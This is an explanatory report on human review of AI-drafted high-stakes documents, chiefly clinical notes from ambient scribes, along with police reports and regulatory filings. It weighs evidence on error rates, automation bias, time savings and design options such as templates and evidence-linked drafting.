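# How much user steering keeps AI-drafted high-stakes documents reliable

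## How a machine draft becomes a signed record

Generative AI systems now write first drafts of documents that professionals sign. In medicine, the usual tool is the ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. Police officers and lawyers also sign machine-drafted reports and court filings. These are high-stakes documents, meaning records or messages that others act on and in which errors can have serious consequences. For example, a pharmacist may fill the dose in a clinical note whether the doctor or the software wrote it.

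In the common arrangement, called draft-and-review, the system writes a complete text and an expert reads, edits and approves it. Steering is a broader term for anything the user does to determine what the system writes, such as supplying facts, choosing a template, giving instructions or selecting content. Much of it can happen before the draft exists, and people disagree about how much a reliable document needs. Most of the measurements come from medicine, so this section follows a clinic note.

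### From the recording to the signature

In an invented visit, a seventy-year-old woman who takes amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, gets dizzy when she stands up. She has no chest pain. Her mother had a stroke. The doctor notices the patient's swollen ankles but does not mention them aloud, proposes cutting the dose from 10 mg to 2.5 mg, then settles on 5 mg.

Before anyone speaks, the doctor decides whether to record the visit at all. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, considers routine follow-up visits a good fit for a scribe. He advises more caution when an interpreter or several relatives take part, the room is noisy, or the visit depends on physical examination. The type of recording also limits what the draft can include. An audio recording does not capture the swollen ankles. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, point out that it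 also misses body language and visible distress. Video allows a more complete draft. In simulated medication histories, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) reports that a scribe working from video omitted 10 of 2,160 data points and got another 36 wrong.

During the visit, the doctor supplies facts by talking. If the doctor had said "both ankles are swollen", the finding would have been in the recording. Kuhn recommends speaking findings and reasoning aloud and pausing the recording for anything that should stay out of it. Kuhn also recommends restating corrections in full ("not 2.5, five milligrams"), because the note can still include a statement the speaker has withdrawn.

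A microphone turns the sound of the visit into a signal, which the device converts into numbers. Speech recognition turns the numbers into a transcript and guesses who said what. A language model then drafts the note from the transcript, formatting instructions and, in some products, the patient's existing record. Each stage depends on the output of the one before it, so an early mistake can reach the note. In a simulated test of five products that Kuhn summarises, 19.5% of transcript errors did. Kuhn also cites home-health recordings in which speech recognition made more errors on Black patients' speech than on White patients'. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *For the record* that the draft takes about a minute for a fifteen-minute visit.

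The template and the standing instructions take effect during that minute. The template sets the note's headings, and an empty "Examination" heading would at least show our doctor a gap. The instructions govern length, format and what to leave out. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (2026) found that the wording of the instruction was crucial to note quality, and that different models gave differing results from the same wording, so instructions that work well in one product may not work as well in another.

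The doctor can change the draft by hand (direct editing) or tell the system what to change, such as "shorten the history, correct the dose", and let it rewrite the text (instruction-based editing). Unlike a hand edit, a rewrite can alter sentences the doctor has already checked, so in principle the doctor has to read the draft again from the start. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) describes clinicians correcting names, doses and test details. It also describes a lot of rearranging, including turning paragraphs into bullet points, moving surgical history to its proper field and cutting duplicated text.

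Approval is the last step. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve any output before further action. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) read 74 official documents, 13 of them directly about AI scribes, and found throughout them the idea that machine-written text is provisional until a clinician reviews and authenticates it. Atiku calls this a "drafting fiction". The documents rely on the clinician's check to keep the record safe, but they don't specify what a reasonable check involves or when the clinician is supposed to find time for it.

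Nobody can reconstruct what happened between draft and signature without an audit trail, which is a stored record of the machine's draft, the changes made to it, and who made them. Products differ in how long they keep audio and transcripts. O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate, which protects the patient's privacy but also removes the only thing anyone could later check the note against.

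### Three ways a draft can be wrong

Invented content is any statement in the draft that its source does not support; medical papers also call it "confabulation" or "hallucination". In our visit, it might be a line recording a normal heart examination that never took place. Missing content is a fact in the source that the document needs but the draft leaves out, such as the dizziness coming on when she stands. (The software did not drop the swollen ankles, because they were never in the recording, but the note is just as incomplete without them.) Distorted content changes the meaning of something in the source. The mother's stroke becomes the patient's own, "no chest pain" loses its "no", or the abandoned 2.5 mg ends up in the plan.

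*Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes Dutch-language notes in which the stomach drug pantoprazole became the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol became a remark that the patient reported no fun. Nobody would sign a note with errors this obvious. The same clinic also caught an error that a tired reader might well have missed. A cardiologist's note included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had only described a history of cancer treatment.

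Missing content seems to be more common than invented content in AI-drafted notes, but less often dangerous. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 notes that an ambient scribe had drafted from their own visits. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 18% of the drafts had missing content and 11.5% had invented content. Another 9.3% contained real material from the visit that was inaccurate or credited to the wrong person, which is close to what this report calls distortion. The physicians also scored how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. They put 9 of the 41 drafts with invented content in the top two grades of severity, compared with 7 of the 64 with missing content. Figures cited by O'Kane and colleagues show a similar pattern. Invented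 content appeared in 1.47% of note sentences, and 3.45% of transcript sentences were omitted, but 44% of the inventions were serious enough to change diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

Counts of missing content may be too low, though, when they come from people reviewing their own drafts. Reviewers can compare a false statement with what they remember, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to check. They can confirm that every sentence in the note is true and still not notice what is missing. To find it, they have to recall or replay the visit, decide what mattered, and look for each item in the note. This takes most of the effort of writing the note, which the scribe was supposed to save. Fluent prose makes omissions even harder to notice because the note seems finished.

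### Automation bias and its neighbours

Reviewers also let through errors that are in plain view. Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking and judgment. Aviation researchers studied it in the 1990s, when cockpit computers had begun to calculate routes and diagnose faults. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

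It takes two forms. A commission error is acting on a wrong output. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. (This "omission" is something a person does, and should not be confused with missing content in a draft, though the one easily leads to the other: the note does not mention the dizziness, so nobody follows it up.)

*Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment by Skitka that shows both forms of automation bias. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft, tracking a target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka warned them that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced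 events, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, even though the gauges contradicted them. Overall, the group with the aid still did better, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. A tool can bias its users and still improve their overall performance, so finding automation bias does not by itself settle whether to use the tool.

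Skitka then asked whether people discount the other evidence or never look at it. Students read three scenarios, set in a plane, a car and a nuclear plant, that gave the computer's recommendation and the gauge reading side by side, and they no longer preferred the computer. That suggests people err because they don't look, at least when looking takes some effort. Students answering written scenarios work under very different conditions from a doctor at the end of a clinic, but the same two forms appear in medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%, compared with no alerts.

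Anchoring is the pull of a first version on later judgment, whether a person or a machine wrote it, and it can look like automation bias. Doctors anchor on their own first diagnoses, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) lists anchoring among the characteristic errors of unassisted clinical reasoning. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, cites an experiment in which people who used a language model as a ghostwriter for advertisements stayed close to its first draft and produced less varied copy. One way to tell anchoring from automation bias is to put a colleague's name on the machine's draft. If reviewers defer just as much, the pull comes from having seen a first version and has little to do with the machine.

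Lack of time is a simpler problem than automation bias, and a separate one. A doctor with forty seconds per note will miss things no matter who or what drafted it. High workload and time pressure do make automation bias more likely, according to Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. But Skitka's two groups did the same tasks for the same length of time and rated them equally difficult, and only one group stopped watching the gauges. More time per note should therefore help a rushed doctor, but it may do little for a reviewer who has stopped expecting to find anything.

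### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a share *d* of drafts contain at least one serious error, and reviewers miss a share *m* of these, in the sense that a serious error is still there after they approve the text. Then *d* × *m* of approved texts carry an error from the machine. Reviewers also make mistakes of their own while editing. Call the share of texts that go wrong only for that reason *a*. The share of signed documents with a residual error, an error still present after the expert has approved the text, is

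*d* × *m* + *a*

The formula is trivial, but it shows why a better model need not mean better records. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented case | Drafts with a serious error (*d*) | Missed in review (*m*) | *d* × *m* | Added by reviewers (*a*) | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, careful readers | 10% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Better model, readers relax somewhat | 4% | 50% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
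| Better model, readers barely look | 4% | 90% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 4.1% |

The better model makes fewer than half as many bad drafts, but whether patients gain depends on how much less vigilant reviewers become in response. If *a* stays the same, the total falls when *m* is below 75% and rises when it is above, because 4% × 75% gives the old 3.0%. Once *d* drops below 3%, the total falls even if reviewers catch nothing, since *m* cannot exceed 100%. People who worry about complacent reviewers and people who expect better models to solve the problem can therefore both be right, at different values of *d*.

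The share of errors that readers miss, *m*, could rise as models improve for at least two reasons. One is automation bias, in which readers who keep finding no errors stop searching. The other is that a better model may eliminate the absurd errors first. The remaining errors would be more plausible, so a reader who works just as hard as before would catch a smaller share of them.

Real values for the formula are hard to find. Taylor and colleagues found errors in the top two grades of severity in 19 of their 356 drafts, which gives a *d* of 5.3%. But the physicians who rated those drafts could report only the errors they noticed, so the true figure for that product was probably higher. The figure also comes from 2024 software, and *d* varies with the visit and the speaker as well as the product. For *m*, O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors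 in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That would be reassuring if it carried over to today's drafts, which are much more fluent.

These totals mean little unless they are compared with the records that the same professionals write unaided. If doctors writing alone leave a serious error in 5% of notes, all three rows of the table are an improvement, but if they do so in 2%, all three are worse, including the one that looks like progress. O'Kane and colleagues cite nursing research in which 50.5% of the patient problems that came up in conversation were missing from the record. They also report that, in a direct comparison with clinicians, AI left out less but added more extraneous or invented content. Counting only invented content will therefore favour the human writers, while counting only omissions will favour the AI. A fair comparison has to apply the same definition of a serious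 error to both, and that definition has to include omissions.

### Measuring what reviewers do

Hospitals rarely know *m*, but their software can easily log how much of each draft changed before signature. Share edited is the number of character changes between the draft and the final text, divided by the length of the longer of the two. If a draft has 2,000 characters, a doctor who deletes a 200-character paragraph of boilerplate has a share edited of 200 ÷ 2,000, or 10%. A doctor who corrects a dose in the plan from 5 mg to 50 mg by typing a single zero might save a life, but has a share edited of only 1 ÷ 2,001, or about 0.05%.

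Products measure editing differently. The vendor in the Davis pilot divided the number of changed words by the number of words in the final note, and found a median change of 9%. This formula can give results above 100% when someone cuts a long draft to a few lines. Dividing by the longer of the two texts prevents that. Anyone ranking products by these figures should first check how each was calculated.

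Share edited records activity and is blind to whether the activity was right. A pair of measures from experiments on AI advice gets closer to that. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have each participant answer alone, then see the machine's advice, then answer again. Two ratios follow:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which they adopted the advice.
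- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which they kept their own answer.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each, but they need to be read together. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and the group that saw advice without explanations scored about 30% on AI reliance and 72% on self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But it also means that participants switched to the wrong answer in 28% of cases, about as often as they switched to the right one (30%). That looks more like a habit of sticking with their first answer than an ability to tell good advice from bad.

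The method depends on the person's first answer. When that answer agrees with the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine or on themselves, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, so Schemmer and colleagues exclude those cases. Passi and colleagues use the same vocabulary but count agreement with correct advice even when the person was already right, so their version will give different numbers for the same behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds three main ways of scoring reliance in the literature and only limited research on whether any of them works across domains.

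The scheme is hard to apply to machine-drafted documents. A doctor who opens a finished draft has not given a first answer, so calculating either ratio requires an experiment rather than ordinary records. Passi and colleagues add that most reliance research treats an output as wholly right or wholly wrong, whereas generated text is often partly right. A note with forty true sentences and one false one fits neither category. Scoring each statement separately helps with the false sentence, but it misses facts that the draft leaves out.

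The four main views of where human control should lie each put the weight on a different part of this process.

- Let the system write a complete draft and have an expert review it, because correcting a text is quicker than composing one and a competent reader will catch what matters.
- Have the expert decide the content first, the findings and conclusions above all, and leave the system only the wording.
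- Build drafts for checking, with a source link on each statement, that is, a pointer to the passage, recording or measurement it rests on.
- Stop treating the reviewer's signature as proof of accuracy, and make the organisations that build and deploy these systems show how often the signed text is wrong.

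## The case for having experts review a complete draft

Supporters of draft-and-review point out that professionals have long signed text they did not write. Senior doctors sign summaries drafted by trainees, and doctors who dictate their notes rely on typists and software to transcribe them. When a machine writes the first draft, the person who knows the patient still reads it, corrects it and takes responsibility for it, so a hospital can adopt the tool without changing anyone's duties.

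Writing from scratch is also hard, and people do it imperfectly. A doctor may have to read weeks of notes to summarise a hospital stay. "It's just too much for any human to process," François Grolleau, who worked on a drafting tool at Stanford, says in Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*. According to *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, more than fifteen years of research show that conventional discharge reports are often incomplete or late. Software can read every note however busy the ward is, so its drafts ought to be more complete.

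One argument for expert review is that people and software leave out different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software and a doctor writing alone each leave out one important fact in ten. If their omissions are independent, a doctor who reviews the software's draft should leave out only one fact in a hundred. But this works only if the doctor still remembers everything they would have remembered without the draft. A doctor who thinks only about what the draft mentions will leave out nearly one fact in ten.

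### The Stanford pilot

Stanford Medicine tried this arrangement for ten weeks from August 2025, on a 24-bed unit with 11 physicians, and published the results in JAMA Network Open in May 2026. Each night, an in-house tool called MedAgentBrief, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted a summary of every patient's stay. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the tool wrote a first draft from the patient's history, physical examination and latest note, revised it against the other notes in date order, and added citations. The physicians received the drafts by secure email every morning and could ignore them.

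They used the drafts for 57% of 384 discharges. Grolleau had not expected such quick adoption. The unit kept the tool for six months after the pilot, until Stanford prepared to switch to a similar product from its records supplier.

Physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts as they stood before editing. They found missing content in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in 2. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm, which leaves 11 with potential for mild harm. (Stanford's own announcement gives 21 for mild harm, but the ratings would then add up to 110.) The draft rated for moderate harm recorded a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers decided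 that this draft posed no risk.

The missing content included plans for stable chronic conditions and, more worryingly, doubts about the diagnosis. If a summary omits that the hospital team was undecided between two diagnoses, the next doctor may treat a guess as settled. The researchers argue that physicians could identify these omissions during review. But the same physicians supplied the omission counts, so the counts, like the Davis ratings, exclude any omissions that nobody noticed. The pilot measured satisfaction, speed and the quality of drafts, but not the errors that remained in the signed summaries. Measuring those would have required someone else to check the summaries against the patients' records.

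The physicians did seem to feel better. Their average score for work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 1.75 to 1.20. But of the ten who answered the survey, two had higher burnout scores than before and three reported a higher mental load. Because the group was so small and was compared only with its own earlier scores, it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the tool.

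The physicians believed the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the logs recorded a saving of three minutes at best, which was not statistically significant. The Stanford University researchers suggest that checking a draft feels like less effort than writing one. April Liang, a physician and co-author, says that she did not save much time, but that one draft drew her attention to a patient's anaemia, which the patient's regular doctor needed to know about. Her example is better evidence for fuller documents than for faster work.

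### Relief and saved time

A larger trial also found more relief than saved time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial that randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of working. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, or about six minutes a day for someone who spends an hour on notes. Physicians with DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits, so the saving in those visits may have been larger.

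Burnout and workload scores improved with both products, although the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. In surveys, physicians reported "occasionally" finding clinically significant inaccuracies, with average scores of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. These answers cover only the errors physicians noticed in the drafts. The trial therefore measured speed and satisfaction well, but not the number of errors left in the signed notes.

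Financial ties may also affect a study's results. O'Kane and colleagues reviewed studies of ambient scribes and found time savings more consistently in those that declared financial ties to the product than in those without such ties. Several studies that reported less writing time also found longer notes, which can shift some of the work to the next reader. The evidence that scribes reduce burnout looks stronger. In the largest survey the review cites, which covered several sites, the share of clinicians who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%.

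The police evidence shows how far estimates and measurements can diverge. Axon, which makes body cameras, also sells software that drafts police reports from their audio. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, most of them Axon employees, report that officers thought the system saved them 21.93 minutes per report, about 42% of their usual writing time. The system leaves marked gaps where the transcript lacks information. Officers have to edit every gap before moving on, and then sign with their full name. The developers intended these steps to make officers read the draft.

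They also had 24 experts compare 113 pairs of reports without knowing which report in each pair had been written with the system. The assisted reports scored higher on terminology (4.20 against 3.97 out of 5) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). Scores for completeness, neutrality and objectivity were about the same. The experts did review reports that officers had finished, but they didn't score factual accuracy, so a report that named the wrong man as the driver could still have scored well on terminology and coherence.

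Anchorage's police department tried Axon's Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. Its deputy chief had hoped it would save significant time but found that it did not, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). Officers used up time the software had saved by reviewing its drafts, and they had to add anything they had seen but not said aloud.

That was one department's judgment, but a randomised trial found something similar. *No man’s hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested Draft One with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers registered their plan in advance and compared when officers started and filed their reports. Techdirt reports that officers with the software were no faster, because they had to cut irrelevant material, fix inaccuracies and add important facts. Many officers still believed it had sped them up, as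 the Stanford physicians did. The trial could have missed a small time saving, but it should have detected one of 40%.

Adams, a former officer, had expected the software to save time, but he was suspicious of an Axon testimonial in which police in Fort Collins, Colorado, credited Draft One with cutting writing time by 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* reports that the number came from officers' own estimates. KQED gives the same department's times as eight minutes per report with the software and 23 without, a cut of 65%. In a summary published by the civil-liberties group ACLU, Adams also cites a study of another police tool that added 18.5 minutes per incident. The evidence that drafts save police officers time is currently mostly self-reported. None of these time figures, including those from the randomised trial, measure errors in the filed reports.

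Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must submit an Investigational New Drug application, which summarises thousands of pages of laboratory and animal studies. Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) report the most dramatic figure in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*: a tool called AutoIND cut the time to a first draft by about 97%. It drafted the written summaries for one application in 3.7 hours and for another in 2.6, compared with roughly 100 hours each for human writers. Some of the researchers work for Weave, which makes AutoIND, and own shares in it. Others work for the drug company Takeda, which funded the study jointly with Weave.

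The researchers timed AutoIND but estimated the 100 hours from the experience of Takeda's writers. More importantly, they counted only the time taken to produce a draft, without any review. If an expert then needed 60 hours to make the first draft fit to submit, the saving would be about 36%. The drafts did need a lot of work. They were three to five times as long as expert-written documents, and in one application's toxicology summary AutoIND scored 6.7% for emphasising the right findings.

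Eser and colleagues also report no critical errors, which seems to conflict with their other findings. They define a critical error as one likely to change how a regulator interprets the drug's safety, efficacy or compliance, and one of their examples is omitting a mandatory analysis of the doses used in animal studies. They later report that AutoIND omitted this analysis every time. A single assessor scored the drafts, and nobody evaluated a finished version, so the study provides very little evidence about whether review works.

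### Drafts compared with unaided writing

If AI drafts were already better than what professionals write alone, reviewers would only have to avoid making them worse. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares the two for 100 stays at the University of California, San Francisco. Physician reviewers read two narratives for each stay, one by a physician and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. They rated overall quality about the same and had no clear preference. The AI narratives were more concise and coherent, but less comprehensive.

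The reviewers looked for inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations, and found an average of 2.91 errors in each AI narrative and 1.82 in each physician's. Individual errors were about equally harmful whoever made them, and six of the AI's errors and five of the physicians' could cause permanent harm or worse. Because the AI made more errors, its narratives scored higher for overall potential harm, but both scores were low, at 0.84 for the AI and 0.36 for the physicians on a scale from 0 to 7.

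A reviewer would have to remove about 37% of the AI's errors, without adding any, to match the physicians' average. That seems a modest requirement, but the study covered only unedited drafts, so it cannot show whether reviewers would meet it. Results also vary with the task. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, blinded reviewers rated AI-written one-line summaries above physicians' for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, though that study also covered only unedited drafts.

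Judging text after people have edited it is a better test of draft-and-review. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for 100 hospital stays at New York University. Trainee doctors read each patient's record for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve each summary drafted by a physician or a language model. Senior physicians compared the edited versions without knowing which had been drafted by the model.

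The edited AI drafts were clearly more complete than the edited physician drafts, by 3 points on a scale from −10 to 10, but slightly worse on invented or erroneous content. In 200 comparisons of such content, the seniors preferred the edited physician draft in 52 and the edited AI draft in 19, and saw no difference in 129. In most of the 52, the physician's version was only slightly better. Errors still survived the editing, and the researchers did not assess how harmful they were.

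The conditions may have exaggerated the problem. The trainees had only three minutes and knew the patients only from their records. The software used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that could not process a whole record at once, so it had to work from summaries of summaries. The researchers attribute many of the mistakes about the order of events to this workaround. Newer models don't need it, and the tool now cites the notes behind each fact.

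Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for expert review in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*. At Kyoto University Hospital, they randomly assigned eye doctors to edit AI drafts or write from scratch. Seventeen doctors completed discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients. Specialists scored the finished documents, without knowing who had written them, on qualities that included accuracy, hallucinations and possible harm. They also scored the AI drafts before editing. Reviewed drafts scored higher than unaided writing in most categories, and unedited drafts did worst, which suggests that the review helped.

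The doctors with drafts finished summaries about a minute sooner and took nearly a minute longer over referrals, but either difference could be due to chance. They spent about six and a half minutes on each summary, compared with the three minutes of editing allowed in New York. The extra time may help explain why the Kyoto drafts turned out better, though the tools and tasks also differed. The trial was small, one specialist scored each case, and the department had helped to develop the software. *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease* also found improvements on several measures when junior physicians reviewed and finalised AI-drafted instructions for patients.

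Radiology is the most favorable test of the idea that people and software miss different things, because the software examines the scan itself. In *Astra*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a model that drafts reports from CT scans. Three junior and three mid-level radiologists at an outside hospital wrote reports with and without its drafts.

| Radiologists | Scan | Average time alone | Average time with a draft | Time saved |
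|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Chest | 379.5 s | 271.5 s | 28% |
| Mid-level | Chest | 539 s | 373 s | 31% |
| Junior | Abdomen | 467 s | 391.5 s | 16% |
| Mid-level | Abdomen | 442.5 s | 415 s | 6% |

Two senior radiologists scored the reports blind. On abdominal scans, where the drafts saved less time, completeness scores rose by about 11% and accuracy scores by about 9%. Wang and colleagues think the radiologists used the time to check findings they might otherwise have missed. In one chest scan, Astra missed a small pouch in the windpipe, and the radiologist working alone missed a tiny lung nodule. The report they produced together covered nearly everything.

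The developers ran this study themselves, and some of them work for the technology company Alibaba. Still, it scored the accuracy of finished reports, which is closer to measuring residual error than most of the research here, although it did not count the remaining errors. Review may also be easier in radiology than in other fields, because a radiologist can compare each statement with the scan on the screen, whereas a doctor checking a scribe's note would have to replay the visit or rely on memory.

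### Who removed the speech-recognition errors

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) provides what looks like the clearest sign that review works. The study covered 217 notes that doctors at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. Over this process, the share of notes with clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8%.

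Most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists. Of the 217 notes, 138 had a clinically significant error when they left the software, 32 after the transcriptionist's corrections and 17 after the doctor's signature. In the earlier formula, the two reviews together had an *m* of about 12%. If the doctors introduced no errors of their own, their *m* was about 53% (17 of 32). They might have caught a larger share of the software's raw mistakes, since the errors that reached them were the ones a professional had already missed.

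An ambient scribe usually has no transcriptionist between the software and the doctor, so the 7.8% figure can't be assumed to apply to it. The errors also differ. In 2016 the doctor chose every word and the software mistranscribed some, turning "serial" into "cereal" or "groin mass" into "grown mass". A language model generates the wording itself, and its mistakes can read as smoothly as the surrounding text.

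Zhou and colleagues worried that shifting the editing from transcriptionists to doctors would let more errors through. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. If doctors can sign a note with a visible gap, they can presumably also sign one with an omission that leaves no mark. Experiments that plant errors in drafts are therefore very important for judging this view.

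## The case for letting experts set the content first

If doctors sign notes with question marks still in them, one remedy is to have them decide the content before the AI writes a draft. The expert states the facts and conclusions, and the AI only turns them into sentences. Supporters argue that writing forces a judgment that reading doesn't. A doctor who writes the assessment for a dizzy patient has to decide whether the patient's blood-pressure drug is the cause, but she could agree with a drafted "dizziness, likely due to amlodipine" without considering any other cause.

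Voigt (2026), in the medical magazine *The Pharos*, questions the assumption that a clinical note can be separated from the thinking it records. Doctors reconstruct the visit and decide what mattered as they write, so a doctor who hands over the writing may also hand over some of those decisions.

Some judges say they already decide a case before AI drafts the ruling. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, said that in areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft a ruling once he has reached his judgment (Wu, 2026, *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*). Two other judges described the same order of work. But a ruling also contains quotations, citations and an account of each side's claims, and deciding who wins doesn't determine any of these. In 2025 two federal judges had to correct filings that cited nonexistent cases and misquoted plaintiffs,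 which they attributed to a clerk and an intern using AI. Deciding the outcome first would not have prevented those errors, so the expert has to set the content in much more detail.

The closest thing to a test of writing before seeing an AI draft is a Yale trial, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026), in which 104 first-year medical students wrote up a simulated visit. Of these, 47 then used an AI note of the same visit to revise their own. Raters who did not know which version they were reading scored ten parts of each note and found little difference between the versions. Talwalkar suggests this may be because the students had formed a judgment before they saw the AI note. The trial can't confirm that, since no group started from the AI note.

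The AI notes may still have had some influence. Only 8 of the 47 AI notes gave the duration of symptoms in the section on the patient's main complaint. After students saw the notes, the number whose own version of that section was fully acceptable fell from 21 to 16. With ten parts to compare, a drop in one could be chance, but some students may have cut a correct detail to match a more concise draft.

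Four designs go further and restrict what the machine can write. A hypothetical scan helps compare them. A radiologist reads a follow-up chest CT and confirms three findings: a 7 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe, unchanged since the last scan; a mildly enlarged heart; and no pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The radiologist misses a healing rib fracture that is also visible on the scan.

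### Templates with marked fields

Lawyers have had software for filling in templates since the 1980s. An expert writes the document once, marks fields for names, dates and amounts, and adds rules for including or dropping a passage. The user answers questions, and the software inserts the answers and copies everything else unchanged. Lauritsen and Westermann (2026) report in *In With the Old* that one American service produces more than a million document packages a year this way for people who need legal help. They consider such software very good at producing error-free court forms but badly suited to helping people write long passages.

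A language model can take over the filling in. Westermann, in *Dallma* (2024), describes a system in which a legal expert writes the template and its rules, and either the user or a model supplies the content. For our scan, a template might give:

> Nodule: right upper lobe, solid, 7 mm, unchanged. Heart: mildly enlarged. Pleural effusion: none.

The model can't add a case of pneumonia, because the template has no field for one. It can still enter "left" as the side.

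How reliably a model follows a template depends on how the software enforces it. *GRAMMAR-LLM* (Tuccio, Bulla and colleagues, 2025) points out that instructing or training a model to follow a format does not ensure that it will, and proposes enforcing the format as the model writes. A language model produces text in small pieces, choosing each from a set of candidates, so software can remove any candidate that would break the format. In the size field, it might allow only a number followed by "mm". The answer will then have the right form but can still be wrong, since the rule would accept 17 mm even if the correct size were 7 mm.

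Templates also make review easier, at least in principle. Artificial Lawyer's *Is There a Role for DocAuto in the Age of GenAI* (2024) argues that a supervisor only has to read the changes to a template the firm has already approved, whereas fluent AI-written text can be mistaken for correct law, especially by a junior reader or late at night.

But a template can produce false statements even without a model. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tested a chest X-ray form at a hospital in Aachen, Germany, in which every field started at "none" or "normal", so a radiologist who skipped a field reported a normal result. If our CT template had a field for bones with the same default, overlooking the fracture would produce a statement that the ribs are normal.

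### Confirmed findings before conclusions

A radiology report usually lists findings and then gives an "impression", a short conclusion for the doctor who ordered the scan. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, propose that a model should draft the impression from findings the radiologist has already confirmed, rather than directly from the images. Both work for Xylemed, a company in Dubai.

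The radiologist dictates as usual. Software transcribes the speech and breaks it into separate entries for the finding, its size, its location and any change since the last scan. It must also record negation, because "mass" and "no mass" differ by one word. The radiologist then checks and corrects the entries, with particular attention to sides, units and negatives. Each measurement keeps a link to its image. The model drafts an impression only after the entries have been corrected, and a separate program checks the draft against them for conflicting sides, empty required fields and claims that no finding supports. The radiologist edits and signs the result.

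For our scan, the impression could read: "Stable 7 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe. Mildly enlarged heart. No pleural effusion." If the model added a second nodule that wasn't there, no entry would support it, and the checking program should detect the error if the draft placed the real nodule in the left lung.

Restricting the inputs doesn't fully determine the conclusion, though. "Benign 7 mm nodule" draws on a confirmed finding, but the radiologist never called the nodule benign. Whether the program flags "benign" depends on how strict its definition of an unsupported claim is. The model could also leave the enlarged heart out of the impression without stating anything false.

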